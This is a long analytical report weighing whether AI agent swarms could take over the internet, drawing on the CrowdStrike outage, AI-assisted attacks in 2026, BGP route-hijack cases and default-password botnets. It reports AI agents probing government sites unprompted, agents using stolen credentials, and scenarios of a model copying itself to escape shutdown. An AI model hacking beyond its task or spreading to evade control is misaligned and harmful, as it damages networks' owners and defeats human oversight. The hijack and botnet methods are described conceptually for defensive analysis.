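The more serious problem for Dhamani's argument is that very different organisations often buy the same software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines, nearly three times as many as those four botnets had infected between them. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft said the damage was wide because many of the businesses using CrowdStrike run critical services.

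The 2024 CrowdStrike update disrupted a quarter of the 500 largest US companies, including every airline among them and about three quarters of the leading banks and healthcare organisations, according to figures from the insurer Parametrix reported in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix estimated the affected companies' combined losses at $5.4 billion, or about $43.6 million each. CrowdStrike had only 18% of the world market, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), so a supplier can evidently be a single point of failure for a whole industry without being close to a monopoly.

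Parametrix's estimate is also a useful check on Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, since even $200 billion would be about 37 times the losses of those large American companies. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and the rest of the world, so the real gap is narrower, but the losses from one accident of this size would still fall far short of Amodei's figure. An attack could do more harm than an accident because the attacker would not help with repairs. After the 2024 accident, CrowdStrike recommended a workaround, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers recover.

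The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed less than 1% of Windows computers and gave nobody control of them. SolarWinds, which GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, compares with it, is a closer precedent for a deliberate attack. Attackers broke into several federal agencies' networks through SolarWinds Orion, a program that many agencies used to manage their networks. This supports Rahul Madduluri's claim that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used suppliers, but it does not show that they could take over the internet. Even an attacker who controlled every machine that crashed in the CrowdStrike failure would have held only a small share of Windows computers. To hold a large share, an attacker would need to compromise suppliers with a far wider reach, and the largest technology companies are also the ones best able to defend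 themselves.

Dhamani's argument therefore still holds against a takeover of the entire internet, and the number of separately run networks is unlikely to fall much by 2027. But having many separate networks offers little protection against an attacker who would be satisfied with the right 1% of it. The Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike’s Update* attributes part of the damage to a lack of backup systems and to growing dependence on outside vendors, and organisations have been slow to correct weaknesses of this kind. By September 2024, GAO had made 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and 528 of them had not been carried out.

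## The case that old weaknesses make smaller seizures the real danger

Many security specialists doubt that AI agents could take over the internet but still expect them to do a lot of harm. They argue that the agents need no new methods. Attackers have broken into computers for decades with stolen passwords, unprotected services and flaws that nobody had fixed. Few people had the skill and patience for such attacks, which often limited the damage. Agents can repeat these attacks faster and more often, and for people who could not have carried them out alone.

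### Rudimentary attacks, repeated by software

Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security company Corridor, helped investigate incidents in 2026 in which AI agents probed government websites while looking for public records. In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, Sabin (2026) quotes him calling the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary". He added that AI models largely exploit kinds of flaws that defenders have "known about for decades" and already know how to prevent.

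*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes rudimentary hacking attempts that failed. It found no case in which the agents reached data that was not already public, so the word "hacks" overstates what happened. The incidents are good evidence that agents will try old attacks without anyone asking them to, which Cable called "quite concerning", but they do not show that old attacks are enough to seize anything.

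Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, told Sabin that none of the attacks were new, "but now a single person with AI can run them at scale." Software can now probe websites and hunt for leaked passwords, which hackers used to do by hand, and it keeps trying on its own.

An attacker who can try this often does not need to be very good. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, who worried about thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". If agents get into only one in every hundred systems they try, a thousand agents each trying a hundred different systems would get into about a thousand. This helps an attacker who will take any victim, but it is much less useful for breaking into one particular bank, because whatever stopped the first attempt will probably stop the others.

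Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar position in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using software written for security testing. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", but it found that the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. An agent can take minutes to find a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

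The NCSC forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The rise it reported in November 2026 fits that forecast, although the NCSC called the rise "marked" and gave no figure.

### Ability without skill

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay for The Guardian in the summer of 2026, Bruce Schneier explains why more people can now carry out cyberattacks. He writes that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, because people could do only what they had learned to do, until computers let them do things they had not learned.

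Schneier begins in 1998, when seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He thinks this was partly bravado, but says that an attack then required skill. The "script kiddies" who came later understood little about computers but used tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now increasing that number dramatically, because most current models can carry out attacks with very little direction, though they still do better when skilled people direct them.

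Schneier also worries that these new attackers, who get their ability from a machine, will have skipped the long training that teaches professionals ethics along with skill. Most doctors know how to poison someone and most bridge engineers know how to destroy a bridge, but very few do, and he credits that training.

The comparison doesn't fit hacking well, because nobody needs a licence to learn it and many highly skilled hackers are criminals. But the number of attackers can grow even if the new ones are no less ethical than the existing ones.

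Schneier considers three ways of keeping the ability from people who would misuse it, and expects all of them to fail:

- AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests. Open models that people run on their own computers will have no such safeguards.
- Companies can report suspicious users to the authorities. This fails for the same reason, and he thinks it would gain "a few months at best".
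- Developers can try to build models that are incapable of hacking. But a model that can find and repair flaws in software has the knowledge to exploit them, and society wants the repairs.

The first two answers depend on his claim that smaller open models, especially several working together, are "just as good" as the leading ones. That claim is probably too strong for the hardest tasks, but this matters less here because a model does not have to match the best ones to exploit a flaw that defenders have known about for decades.

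Others give skill a larger role. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", The Record reported. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out by the software they build around a model, and no longer by the techniques they ask it for. That software lets the model carry out one stage of an attack after another by itself, and building it takes skill. Once someone has published it, though, others may need almost no skill to use it, as with the script kiddies' tools.

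### Fifty dollars a victim

Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, offers some evidence that skill was in short supply. Before the 2016 break-in at the taxi company Uber, two criminals had hired a programmer to test leaked passwords automatically, and more than 100,000 of them worked. When the police caught the criminals, they had used the passwords of only two organisations, Uber and one other. Sanabria concludes that there were too few attackers to exploit all the easy targets.

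AI agents could end that shortage. Sanabria describes research by NorForge, a consultancy, on criminals who launched attacks with a free program that takes a goal from the user and leaves the steps to AI models. NorForge could watch them because they had forgotten to secure their own systems. Some typed requests of two or three words for credit cards or cryptocurrency, and the program found both, so an amateur's skill was enough to carry out these attacks.

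In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a case similar to that of the criminals in NorForge's study. A novice broke into 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and left serious flaws in his own work.

The program in NorForge's study failed about 90% of the time, but the attacks cost only $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful break-in. Sanabria thinks running models on the criminals' own machines would have been even cheaper. Hutchins estimated that each success against the AI Security Institute's simulated company network cost $8,000 to $42,000, at least 160 times as much as a break-in in NorForge's study. The two figures measure different things, because the model in the institute's test had to take over an entire network, while the criminals took whatever was easiest to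 reach.

Hutchins's remark that a criminal could hire several people for the money does not apply at $50, and the running costs that Rob T. Lee calls a leash hardly restrain anyone at that price. But multiplying $50 by the number of networks on the internet would underestimate the price of a takeover, because the cost per victim would rise as the easy targets ran out. NorForge also saw only criminals careless enough to leave their systems open, so its figures may be a poor guide to competent ones.

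### A year of outages

For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, including enthusiasts for AI and fierce critics of it. All of them expected constant, highly disruptive attacks over the following 18 months. They described 2027 as the year cyber trouble becomes, like the weather, something people have to live with. Even their best case included regular outages that cut people off from their bank or from air travel for a day.

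Most of these leaders spoke privately, so the basis for their expectations is hard to check. Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund, was more specific. It wrote in November 2026 that it was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year".

Some of the disruption may happen without a successful attack. VandeHei and Allen report that most of the outages earlier that November seemed to come from companies and governments hurrying to secure their systems. They expect more outages because many organisations will be upgrading old software at once and some will make mistakes.

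None of this would be a takeover, because the criminals want different things and do not take orders from one another. They might interfere with one another. NorForge pointed out that more capable criminals could steal from the careless ones it had been watching.

### Faster attacks still meet old defences

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still be less alarmed because, as Hutchins argues, the remedies are old too. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that companies can monitor their agents, restrict what they may do and detect unusual behaviour. These controls make the agents slower and less capable, but he called that "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

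The NCSC's findings also support the sceptics. Martin quotes its judgement that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future attack software may be stealthier. A reader of Schneier's blog added that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a defence that keeps one out will keep out all of them. This is a good point if they all use the same few tools, but the reader conceded that a gap that lets one in may let in the rest.

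It is also unclear how far AI has increased the total number of attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if some criminals switched from older tools to AI.

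Many owners have not put these defences in place, just as many have not followed Hutchins's advice. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published advice on AI-enabled attacks. Schneier notes that it repeated what security professionals had recommended for years, including at the Senate hearing in 1998. Organisations that ignored the advice for 28 years may not follow it within months. Until now, many of them escaped harm because no attacker had found the time to try breaking in.

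The NCSC warned in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### What if the agents keep improving?

People who fear a takeover instead object that all this evidence comes from weak agents or unskilled users. Cable's hacking attempts date from May and June 2026, while Amodei's forecast is about a more capable swarm in 2027.

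Recent tests support them. On 1 December 2026, a week after stressing how familiar the attacks were, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The institute had not planted any flaws for them to find. The NCSC's two posts are compatible, since the earlier one describes what attackers were doing and the later one describes what the best models could do. If Schneier is right about open models, attackers will not have to wait long for models that good.

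Better agents would make many small seizures more likely, so progress in agents does not refute Cable, Morgenstern or Schneier. But it makes it less safe to assume that the seizures will stay small. Whether they do depends on what agents can do without people, and on whether the agents or their users can keep what they take.

### Four questions that divide the three views

The people who fear a takeover, the sceptics and those who expect many smaller seizures disagree mainly about four matters of fact:

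- **How little skill did past seizures take?** If amateurs have already seized large parts of the internet, giving their abilities to many more people is dangerous even if AI never invents a new attack. If the large seizures needed professionals or state teams, cheap agents in unskilled hands will probably produce mostly small ones.
- **Can agents act without people?** Amodei's swarm has to start and sustain an attack that nobody wanted. Morgenstern's single person with AI only has to launch one.
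- **Can agents run on what they seize?** Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, agrees with Aguirre that people could not unplug a leading model, and expects it to copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, shares Thickstun's objection about hardware and sees "a zero chance" of this for Anthropic's most capable models. Johnson reports both opinions. A criminal who rents an AI model to steal credit cards has no need for it to copy itself.
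- **Can anyone hold what they have seized?** Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called Amodei's forecast "not a credible warning", partly because it does not explain how the botnet would persist or escape the police. Thieves can profit from access that lasts an afternoon, but a takeover has to last.

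## Route hijacks: the skill they took and what they gained

BGP announcements are visible to other networks, and public archives have stored them for decades, so route hijacks are unusually well documented. Anyone can work out afterwards when a false route appeared, how far it spread and when it stopped. People can learn much less from the archives about who was responsible or what happened to the diverted traffic, and the evidence for that comes mostly from the victims.

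### Why false routes spread and smaller ones win

A false route spreads the same way as a true one. CircleID's *Pakistan hijacks YouTube* describes the underlying problem as transitive trust. If one network trusts its provider, and the provider trusts a customer, the first network may act on the customer's mistakes without having dealt with that customer. The provider is in the best position to stop a false route, since it has a contract with the customer and can find out which addresses the customer holds. Networks further away have much less information for checking the route.

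Routers prefer smaller blocks so that a network can direct traffic for some of its addresses differently from the rest. Suppose a company holds 65,536 consecutive addresses and moves 256 of them to an office overseas. It can keep its large announcement and add a small one for the office, and the office's traffic will go to the right place. Similarly, a postal worker with one instruction for all of France and another for a single street in Lyon would follow the second for a letter to that street.

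But routers follow this rule no matter who made the announcement. When two networks announce the same block, traffic usually splits between them, depending on which route each of the other networks prefers. When a false announcement covers a smaller block, every network that accepts it sends that block's traffic along the false route, even though the owner's announcement is still there.

### Mistakes that spread around the world

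On 25 April 1997 a small American company, Management Analysis, Incorporated (MAI), accidentally disrupted much of the internet. Bono (1997) explained in *7007 Explanation and Apology* that a customer had sent about 23,000 routes to MAI's border router (network number 7007), which did not filter that customer's announcements. The router split the routes into smaller blocks and announced them as its own, possibly because of a software bug. Sprint, a much larger carrier, passed them on, and one engineer wrote that day that "most of the internet disappeared".

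MAI noticed within about 15 minutes and switched off all its routers within 45. But Freedman (1997), in *Time Frame*, reported that Sprint kept redistributing the routes for some time. Bono doubted that he could repeat the event if he tried. Van Allen (1997), in *Wow, AS7007!*, thought it showed that nearly anyone with a BGP router could wreck the world's routing tables. Router makers later added a limit on how many routes a neighbour could send before the router cut it off, according to *Murphy's Law Strikes Again*, but proposals for signed routing data made no progress for a long time.

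The next famous case came on 24 February 2008, when Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing 256 of YouTube's addresses as its own. RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out addresses in Europe and the Middle East, found in *YouTube Hijacking* that Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW Global, forwarded the announcement to the rest of the world. Refice's *YouTube Prefix Hijacking* puts the start at 18:47 UTC. YouTube responded 80 minutes later by announcing the same 256 addresses itself, and service returned to normal at 21:03, after PCCW had withdrawn the false routes.

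The deliberate block had an unintended effect outside Pakistan. LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents* describes later government hijacks of Twitter, including one in Russia in 2022, that spread abroad in the same way.

Princeton CITP's *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* mentions an even larger case from 2010, in which China Telecom drew internet traffic through its network for 18 minutes. The false routes covered about 15% of the internet's destinations. The article gives that figure as the share of traffic, which was probably far smaller. The three cases show that a single network can disrupt routing worldwide without anyone intending it. They also ended within hours, partly because the networks involved had no reason to keep them going.

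### Stealing cryptocurrency

Thieves do have a reason to keep a hijack going, and most of the well-documented thieves wanted cryptocurrency. New coins go to "miners", whose machines compete to solve calculations. Most miners join a pool, which hands out the work and shares the rewards. Litke and Stewart (2014), in *BGP Hijacking for Cryptocurrency Profit*, found that someone diverted miners' connections to an impostor pool between February and May 2014. The miners' machines kept working, but the hijacker collected about $83,000 in rewards. The diverted traffic came from 51 networks at 19 internet providers, including Amazon and other large hosting companies.

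Each of the 22 hijacks lasted about 30 seconds, according to CoinDesk (2014). That was long enough because miners stayed connected to the impostor after the true route returned. The hijacker's often-quoted earnings of $9,000 a day were a peak, and the average over four months was closer to $700. Mcconachie (2014), in *BGP Hijacker Steals Bitcoins*, reports that the hijacker used an administrator's compromised account at a Canadian internet provider. Users of cryptocurrency forums first noticed the attacks on 22 March, 47 days after they began, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybercriminals Steal Cryptocurrency from Mining Pools Via BGP Hijacking*.

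In April 2018 a hijacker attacked the internet's name service, which translates a website's name into its address. Internet Society's *Another BGP Hijacking Event Highlights the Importance of MANRS and Routing Security* reports that the provider eNet announced addresses belonging to Amazon's name servers, and the carrier Hurricane Electric received the announcement. For two hours, impostor servers answered queries for only one site, MyEtherWallet, where people manage their cryptocurrency, and sent its visitors to a fake copy. The false answers reached Cloudflare's name service in cities from Chicago to Perth.

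Browsers warned visitors that the fake site had no valid certificate, the digital document that confirms a site's identity, but some people ignored the warning. On the day of the hijack, Korsbäck (2018) estimated in *The story about MyEtherWallet.com hijack* that the thieves had immediately taken about $150,000. The stolen money seemed to be going to an account holding $17 million, but there is no good reason to assume all of that came from the hijack.

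On 3 February 2022, thieves robbed KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service. According to Internet Society's *KlaySwap*, they diverted traffic meant for an outside supplier rather than for KLAYswap itself, and turned a program that KLAYswap's site loaded from that supplier into a tool for redirecting payments. They avoided the browser warning by obtaining a valid certificate. The authority that issues certificates checks who controls a site by contacting it over the internet, so a hijacker who controls the route can answer in the owner's place. The Princeton researchers knew of no earlier attack that had completely bypassed the protection certificates provide.

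The thieves took about $1.9 million from 325 wallets in two hours. The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack* says they then stopped the hijack themselves to avoid setting off warnings at other sites that used the same program. According to Madory's *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, another hijacker stole about $235,000 in August 2022 from users of Celer Bridge, which converts one cryptocurrency into another. The hijack lasted about three hours.

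### Disrupting a carrier with one password

In January 2024 an attacker disrupted Orange Spain, one of the country's largest carriers, without running a network of their own. Malware had stolen an employee's login for Orange's account at RIPE NCC, which had a weak password and no two-factor authentication. The attacker used the account to change Orange's signed RPKI records, and networks that checked those records began rejecting Orange's genuine routes.

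Much of Orange's traffic was lost for several hours, and the attacker boasted about it on social media. The attack disrupted traffic without diverting it to anyone, and nobody is known to have made money from it. But it took only an amateur's skill. The weak point was an ordinary login that protected a very powerful account, and the damage depended on other networks following good security practice.

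### From diverted traffic to infected servers

A hijack in August 2026 is the most relevant to the dispute over a takeover, because it gave the attacker a way into other people's servers. The target was Softaculous, whose program Virtualizor helps hosting companies manage the virtual servers they rent out. The attacker diverted traffic for 256 addresses at the German hosting company Hetzner, including those from which Virtualizor's customers fetched updates. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* confirms that the attacker obtained a valid certificate and sent some customers a malicious update. The update program did not check for a digital signature, so it could not recognise the fake.

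The incident lasted 33 hours, in two waves. Virtualizor examined routing data from 368 vantage points around the world. At the peaks, about 72% of them were sending this traffic to the attacker, but the average over the whole period was only about 28% because the false route kept appearing and disappearing. These percentages measure the share of networks, not the amount of traffic.

After 12 hours and repeated complaints from Softaculous, Hetzner announced the same small block of addresses itself, and the diversion stopped within minutes. But Hetzner's announcement disappeared that afternoon, and about five and a half hours later the attacker resumed the diversion for another ten hours.

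A server received the malicious update only if it checked for updates while its traffic was going to the attacker. Virtualizor believes this affected "a handful of servers". It cannot list them all, because the attacker answered the requests and Virtualizor's logs did not record them. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP hijack targets Virtualizor to deliver malicious updates*, notes that the company did not say who was responsible.

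A handful could still matter, since a single Virtualizor control server can manage hundreds of others, according to a report carried by AUSCERT (2026), an Australian computer emergency team. The malicious software also stayed on infected servers after the true route returned. Route hijacks can therefore now yield more than traffic, contrary to the common reassurance. This hijack also supports Rahul Madduluri's argument about shared suppliers, because the attacker reached a supplier's customers without breaking into the supplier. But the method would have failed against updates with properly checked signatures, a protection that large software companies have used for years.

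### Two other campaigns in 2026

In November 2026 a hijacker repeated the kind of mining theft seen in 2014. *Bitcoin Hashrate Hijacking Detected on Stratum V1*, by the mining pool operator Braiins, lists 19 episodes in Latin America between 7 and 12 November, lasting from 90 seconds to three hours. On 20 November four more episodes, mostly in Europe, each diverted the work of between 1,050 and 1,600 mining sites. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining*, dates the start of the campaign to 20 November, but Braiins' logs show episodes from 7 November.

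Miners raised the alarm after seeing their machines run at full speed while the pool recorded no work from them. At the attack's peak, the hijacker was receiving the results of 1.9 quintillion calculations per second (Torpey, 2026, *Hackers Have Been Remotely Hijacking Bitcoin Miners' Computing Power*). Mining chips perform only one kind of calculation and cannot run an AI model, and the hijacker controlled only the work sent to them. The diverted rewards came to less than $17,000 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites*).

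The weakness was the same as in 2014. Many mining machines still use an unencrypted connection and cannot check whether they have reached the real pool. Braiins sells mining services and has a commercial interest in persuading miners to switch, but encryption would fix this problem.

The other campaign lasted much longer. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) traced false routes involving three large Chinese carriers from 10 June to 14 October. At first two networks claimed 13 small blocks of the carriers' addresses, for a median of 5.5 minutes at a time. From 19 July the false routes correctly named a carrier as the owner but invented a connection between the carrier and one of the two networks. On 1 August these routes covered 1,294 blocks. By the end of September the number had fallen to 76, and it stayed there for 16 days.

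This is the main exception to the pattern of hijacks lasting only hours, but the archives cannot show how much traffic followed the invented paths. A route that one distant network accepts may attract very little traffic.

### Simple to announce, harder to be heard

Each hijack below is rated by the minimum skill it required, which makes the cases easier to compare. The ratings are approximate, especially where nobody has identified the attacker.

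| Case | Least skill | Access | Time held | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI, 1997 | Operator error | Its own network | 45 minutes, longer at Sprint | None |
| YouTube, 2008 | Operator error | A national carrier | 2¼ hours | None outside Pakistan |
| Mining pools, 2014 | Professional | Administrator's account at a provider | 22 bursts of 30 seconds | $83,000 |
| MyEtherWallet, 2018 | Professional | Another company's network | 2 hours | About $150,000 |
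| KLAYswap, 2022 | Professional | Another company's network | 2 hours | $1.9 million |
| Celer Bridge, 2022 | Professional | Another company's network | 3 hours | $235,000 |
| Orange Spain, 2024 | Amateur | Stolen registry login | Several hours of disruption | None known |
| Chinese carriers, 2026 | Professional | Two networks with providers | Minutes at first, then weeks | Unknown |
| Virtualizor, 2026 | Professional | Probably a hosting company's network | 22 hours out of 33 | A handful of servers |
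| Mining pools, 2026 | Professional | Unknown | 90 seconds to 3 hours at a time | Under $17,000 |

The announcement takes little skill, and two of the widest disturbances in the table were mistakes. In the thefts, most of the professional work went into setting up the impostor site or server that received the diverted traffic, and into choosing something worth stealing.

An attacker also needs other networks to accept the false routes. SecurityWeek notes that two networks can exchange routes only after people at both ends have set up the connection by hand, so someone with an ordinary home connection cannot join in. The 2014 hijacker used a stolen account to get around this. In the Virtualizor case, Kentik suspects either a break-in at the hosting company NexonHost or a customer who exploited gaps in its security (*Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*). The Princeton researchers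 rate the complexity of a hijack as "moderate", which seems fair for the attack as a whole.

An attacker needs access to only one network whose providers are careless about which route announcements they accept. This is a real obstacle for an amateur but a modest one for a patient professional.

### Why most hijacks are short

Hijackers face a trade-off between the size of a hijack and how long it lasts. Diverting a popular service gets noticed quickly because the service stops working. A hijacker could avoid this by passing the traffic on to its real destination, but for a large service that requires enormous capacity, which the small provider DQE lacked in 2019. The thieves therefore kept their hijacks small or brief, and the KLAYswap thieves ended theirs voluntarily.

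Hijacks can last longer when the addresses are unused, because there are no visitors to complain. Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT* describes a fake version of the Japanese carrier NTT that took over unused address ranges belonging to Siemens and others. The hijacker gets addresses with a respectable history, which can be useful for sending spam, but no working devices.

A government may also have more patience than a thief. LACNIC's history includes a six-day series of hijacks in August 2013 by Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, on behalf of a special unit of Italy's military police. Leaked emails show that the police had lost contact with computers they were spying on, and the hijack helped to restore it. So a hijacker can use a false route to recover control of machines as well as to gain it. That would help anyone trying to maintain a botnet, and botnets have been a far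 larger source of devices than hijacks. But the police had already infected those computers by other means.

The five cryptocurrency thefts together took about $2.4 million. The CrowdStrike accident of 2024 cost the average large American company it affected about 18 times as much. Hijackers who were never caught may have stolen more, and a state spying on traffic would have no reason to publish its results. Still, there is little public evidence that route hijacks alone could cause the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears, or give an attacker lasting control of a large share of the internet.

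### What RPKI checks and what it misses

RPKI addresses the simplest kind of hijack, in which one network claims another's addresses as its own. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce the block and the smallest piece of it that network may announce separately. Other networks check each announcement against these records and can reject the route if the wrong network announces it or the piece is too small. If no record exists, they normally accept the route, because rejecting every route without a record would cut off large parts of the internet.

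The system works only if an address block has a record and networks check announcements against it. The 13 small address blocks in the first stage of the campaign against Chinese carriers had no records, so checking could not help. After the campaign, BGPKIT found that 12 of the 13 had records that would make the same false announcements invalid.

RPKI does not check whether the rest of the path is genuine. In the Virtualizor hijack, the false route named Hetzner, the rightful holder, at its far end, and Hetzner's record allowed blocks as small as the hijacked one, so Kentik found that networks checking RPKI rated the route as valid. A holder can reduce this risk by allowing only the block sizes it announces. The second stage of the Chinese campaign exposed the same limit, because the carriers did own the addresses and only the connection was false.

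Engineers created RPKI's framework in 2008, and Cloudflare (2020) celebrated the 200,000th signed record. In May 2024, the share of IPv4 routes with a valid record passed one half. This is substantial progress, but a record protects its holder only on networks that check it.

Two newer methods check the path. With BGPsec, every network along a route signs the announcement before passing it on. Hardly anyone uses it because it puts a heavy load on routers and fully protects a path only if every network on it takes part. With ASPA, a lighter method, each network publishes a signed list of its providers. Other networks can then reject a path in which an unlisted network appears as a provider. This could have exposed the invented connections to the Chinese carriers if the carriers had published their lists and other networks had checked them. Like RPKI records, these lists will take years to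 spread.

Many certificate authorities also now check from several places on the internet who controls a website, so a hijack that affects only one region should no longer produce a valid certificate. The Virtualizor attacker still obtained one, probably because the false route had reached so many networks.

### Monitoring and government rules

Public monitoring can spot a new false route within minutes, and holders of addresses can sign up for alerts. But somebody has to look for the right thing and act on the warning. BGPKIT's first analysis dated the end of the Chinese campaign to 7 July because it searched only for false claims of ownership. Searching the whole path added more than three months to the campaign's known length. Softaculous says Hetzner never alerted it to the hijack of Hetzner's own addresses, and in November the first reports came from puzzled miners.

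Governments have mostly encouraged better routing security rather than set firm technical requirements. The White House roadmap of 2024 recommended RPKI to network operators but did not require private companies to adopt it. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the nine largest American broadband providers write confidential plans for securing their routing and report publicly on their progress. European Union rules adopted in October 2024 go further, requiring cloud companies, data centres and some other digital services to follow best practice in routing security. The Dutch government committed to adopting RPKI on its own networks by the end of 2024.

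Rules like these get more networks to check routes, but they apply only within one jurisdiction, so a hijacker can look for a careless provider elsewhere. The rules still help, because a false route spreads less far each time a large carrier refuses it, as AT&T did in 2019.

### Could an AI agent hijack a route?

No AI agent is publicly known to have hijacked a route. The attackers behind the Virtualizor and mining hijacks of 2026 remain unidentified, so nobody can rule out that AI helped them, but nothing in those attacks required it. People carried out similar thefts long before capable agents existed.

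A capable agent could probably handle the technical side of a route announcement. Access is the more important barrier, but it is weaker than it sounds, because in at least two of these cases the attackers got it with stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents also used stolen credentials against Hugging Face. An agent that obtained a network administrator's password could cause serious disruption, and the Virtualizor case suggests that it might also use a few hours of diverted traffic to take control of some servers.

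Keeping hijacked traffic is harder than taking it, because intelligence does not give the hijacker authority over other networks' routers. In August, Hetzner took 12 hours to respond but then recovered almost all the traffic in about ten minutes.

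## Botnets built on default passwords: the skill they took and how long they lasted

Since at least 2012, attackers have used default passwords to take control of hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and video recorders at a time. Route hijacking, by contrast, has rarely given attackers control of other people's machines.

### A survey run on strangers' devices

The Carna botnet began when someone jokingly suggested trying a common factory login at random internet addresses, according to *Internet Census 2012*, its anonymous maker's report. The login worked so often that the maker estimated at least 100,000 devices were open to anyone, and decided to use them to survey the whole internet. Building the system took six months. It ran from March to December 2012 on up to about 420,000 devices, mostly home routers and television set-top boxes, without their owners' permission.

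Getting in took only an amateur's skill, because four default passwords opened hundreds of thousands of devices, but making the devices work together took a competent programmer. The botnet's maker used only about a quarter of the open devices. Most of the others were too limited to run the software, and the maker deliberately left out rarer models, some of which controlled industrial machinery or door locks.

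The botnet's software disappeared whenever a device restarted, and many restarted every few days, so the botnet searched the whole internet every 24 hours to find them again. About 85% of the devices were available at any one time. A botnet like this can last for months, even though it repeatedly loses each device, as long as the owners never change the default passwords.

During testing, Carna's maker found a malicious program called Aidra on one of the devices and changed Carna's software to block it. Carna reached about 100,000 devices within a day, and the maker thought Aidra had taken a little more than half that number. Botnet operators have competed for the same devices ever since.

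Most of this account comes from the botnet's maker, who said they built it for fun. The maker published the survey data but not the botnet's code. Shukla (2013) presented network operators with an analysis of the compromised devices. It gave the number with an identifiable hardware address as about 1.2 million, the same figure the maker gave.

These devices were a small part of the internet. The survey found about 450 million addresses that were in use and reachable. If 420,000 was a quarter of the open devices, there were about 1.7 million of them, or fewer than four for every thousand reachable addresses. Even someone who took over all of them would have been far from controlling the internet of 2012.

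### Mirai's first day

Three young men built Mirai in 2016 to make money from the computer game Minecraft. Two of them, Rutgers University student Paras Jha and Josiah White, ran a company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks to people who hosted the game. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the company launched such attacks and then offered to stop them. The third, Dalton Norman, helped build the botnet behind the scheme.

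The best account of what followed is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). The researchers monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for observation. Anything that tries to connect to such an address is probably searching the internet at random, and Mirai's attempts had a pattern that almost no other software produced.

Mirai carried a list of 62 factory log-ins and tried a few of them on each device it found. On 1 August 2016 it infected 834 devices in its first minute, about 11,000 in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours. It spread more slowly than the older Blaster worm, doubling about every 75 minutes compared with every nine for Blaster. By September the botnet had settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices.

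That was enough to overwhelm some well-protected targets. On 21 September Mirai hit the blog of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with 623 gigabits per second, about 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai, the company protecting the blog, had to stop protecting it.

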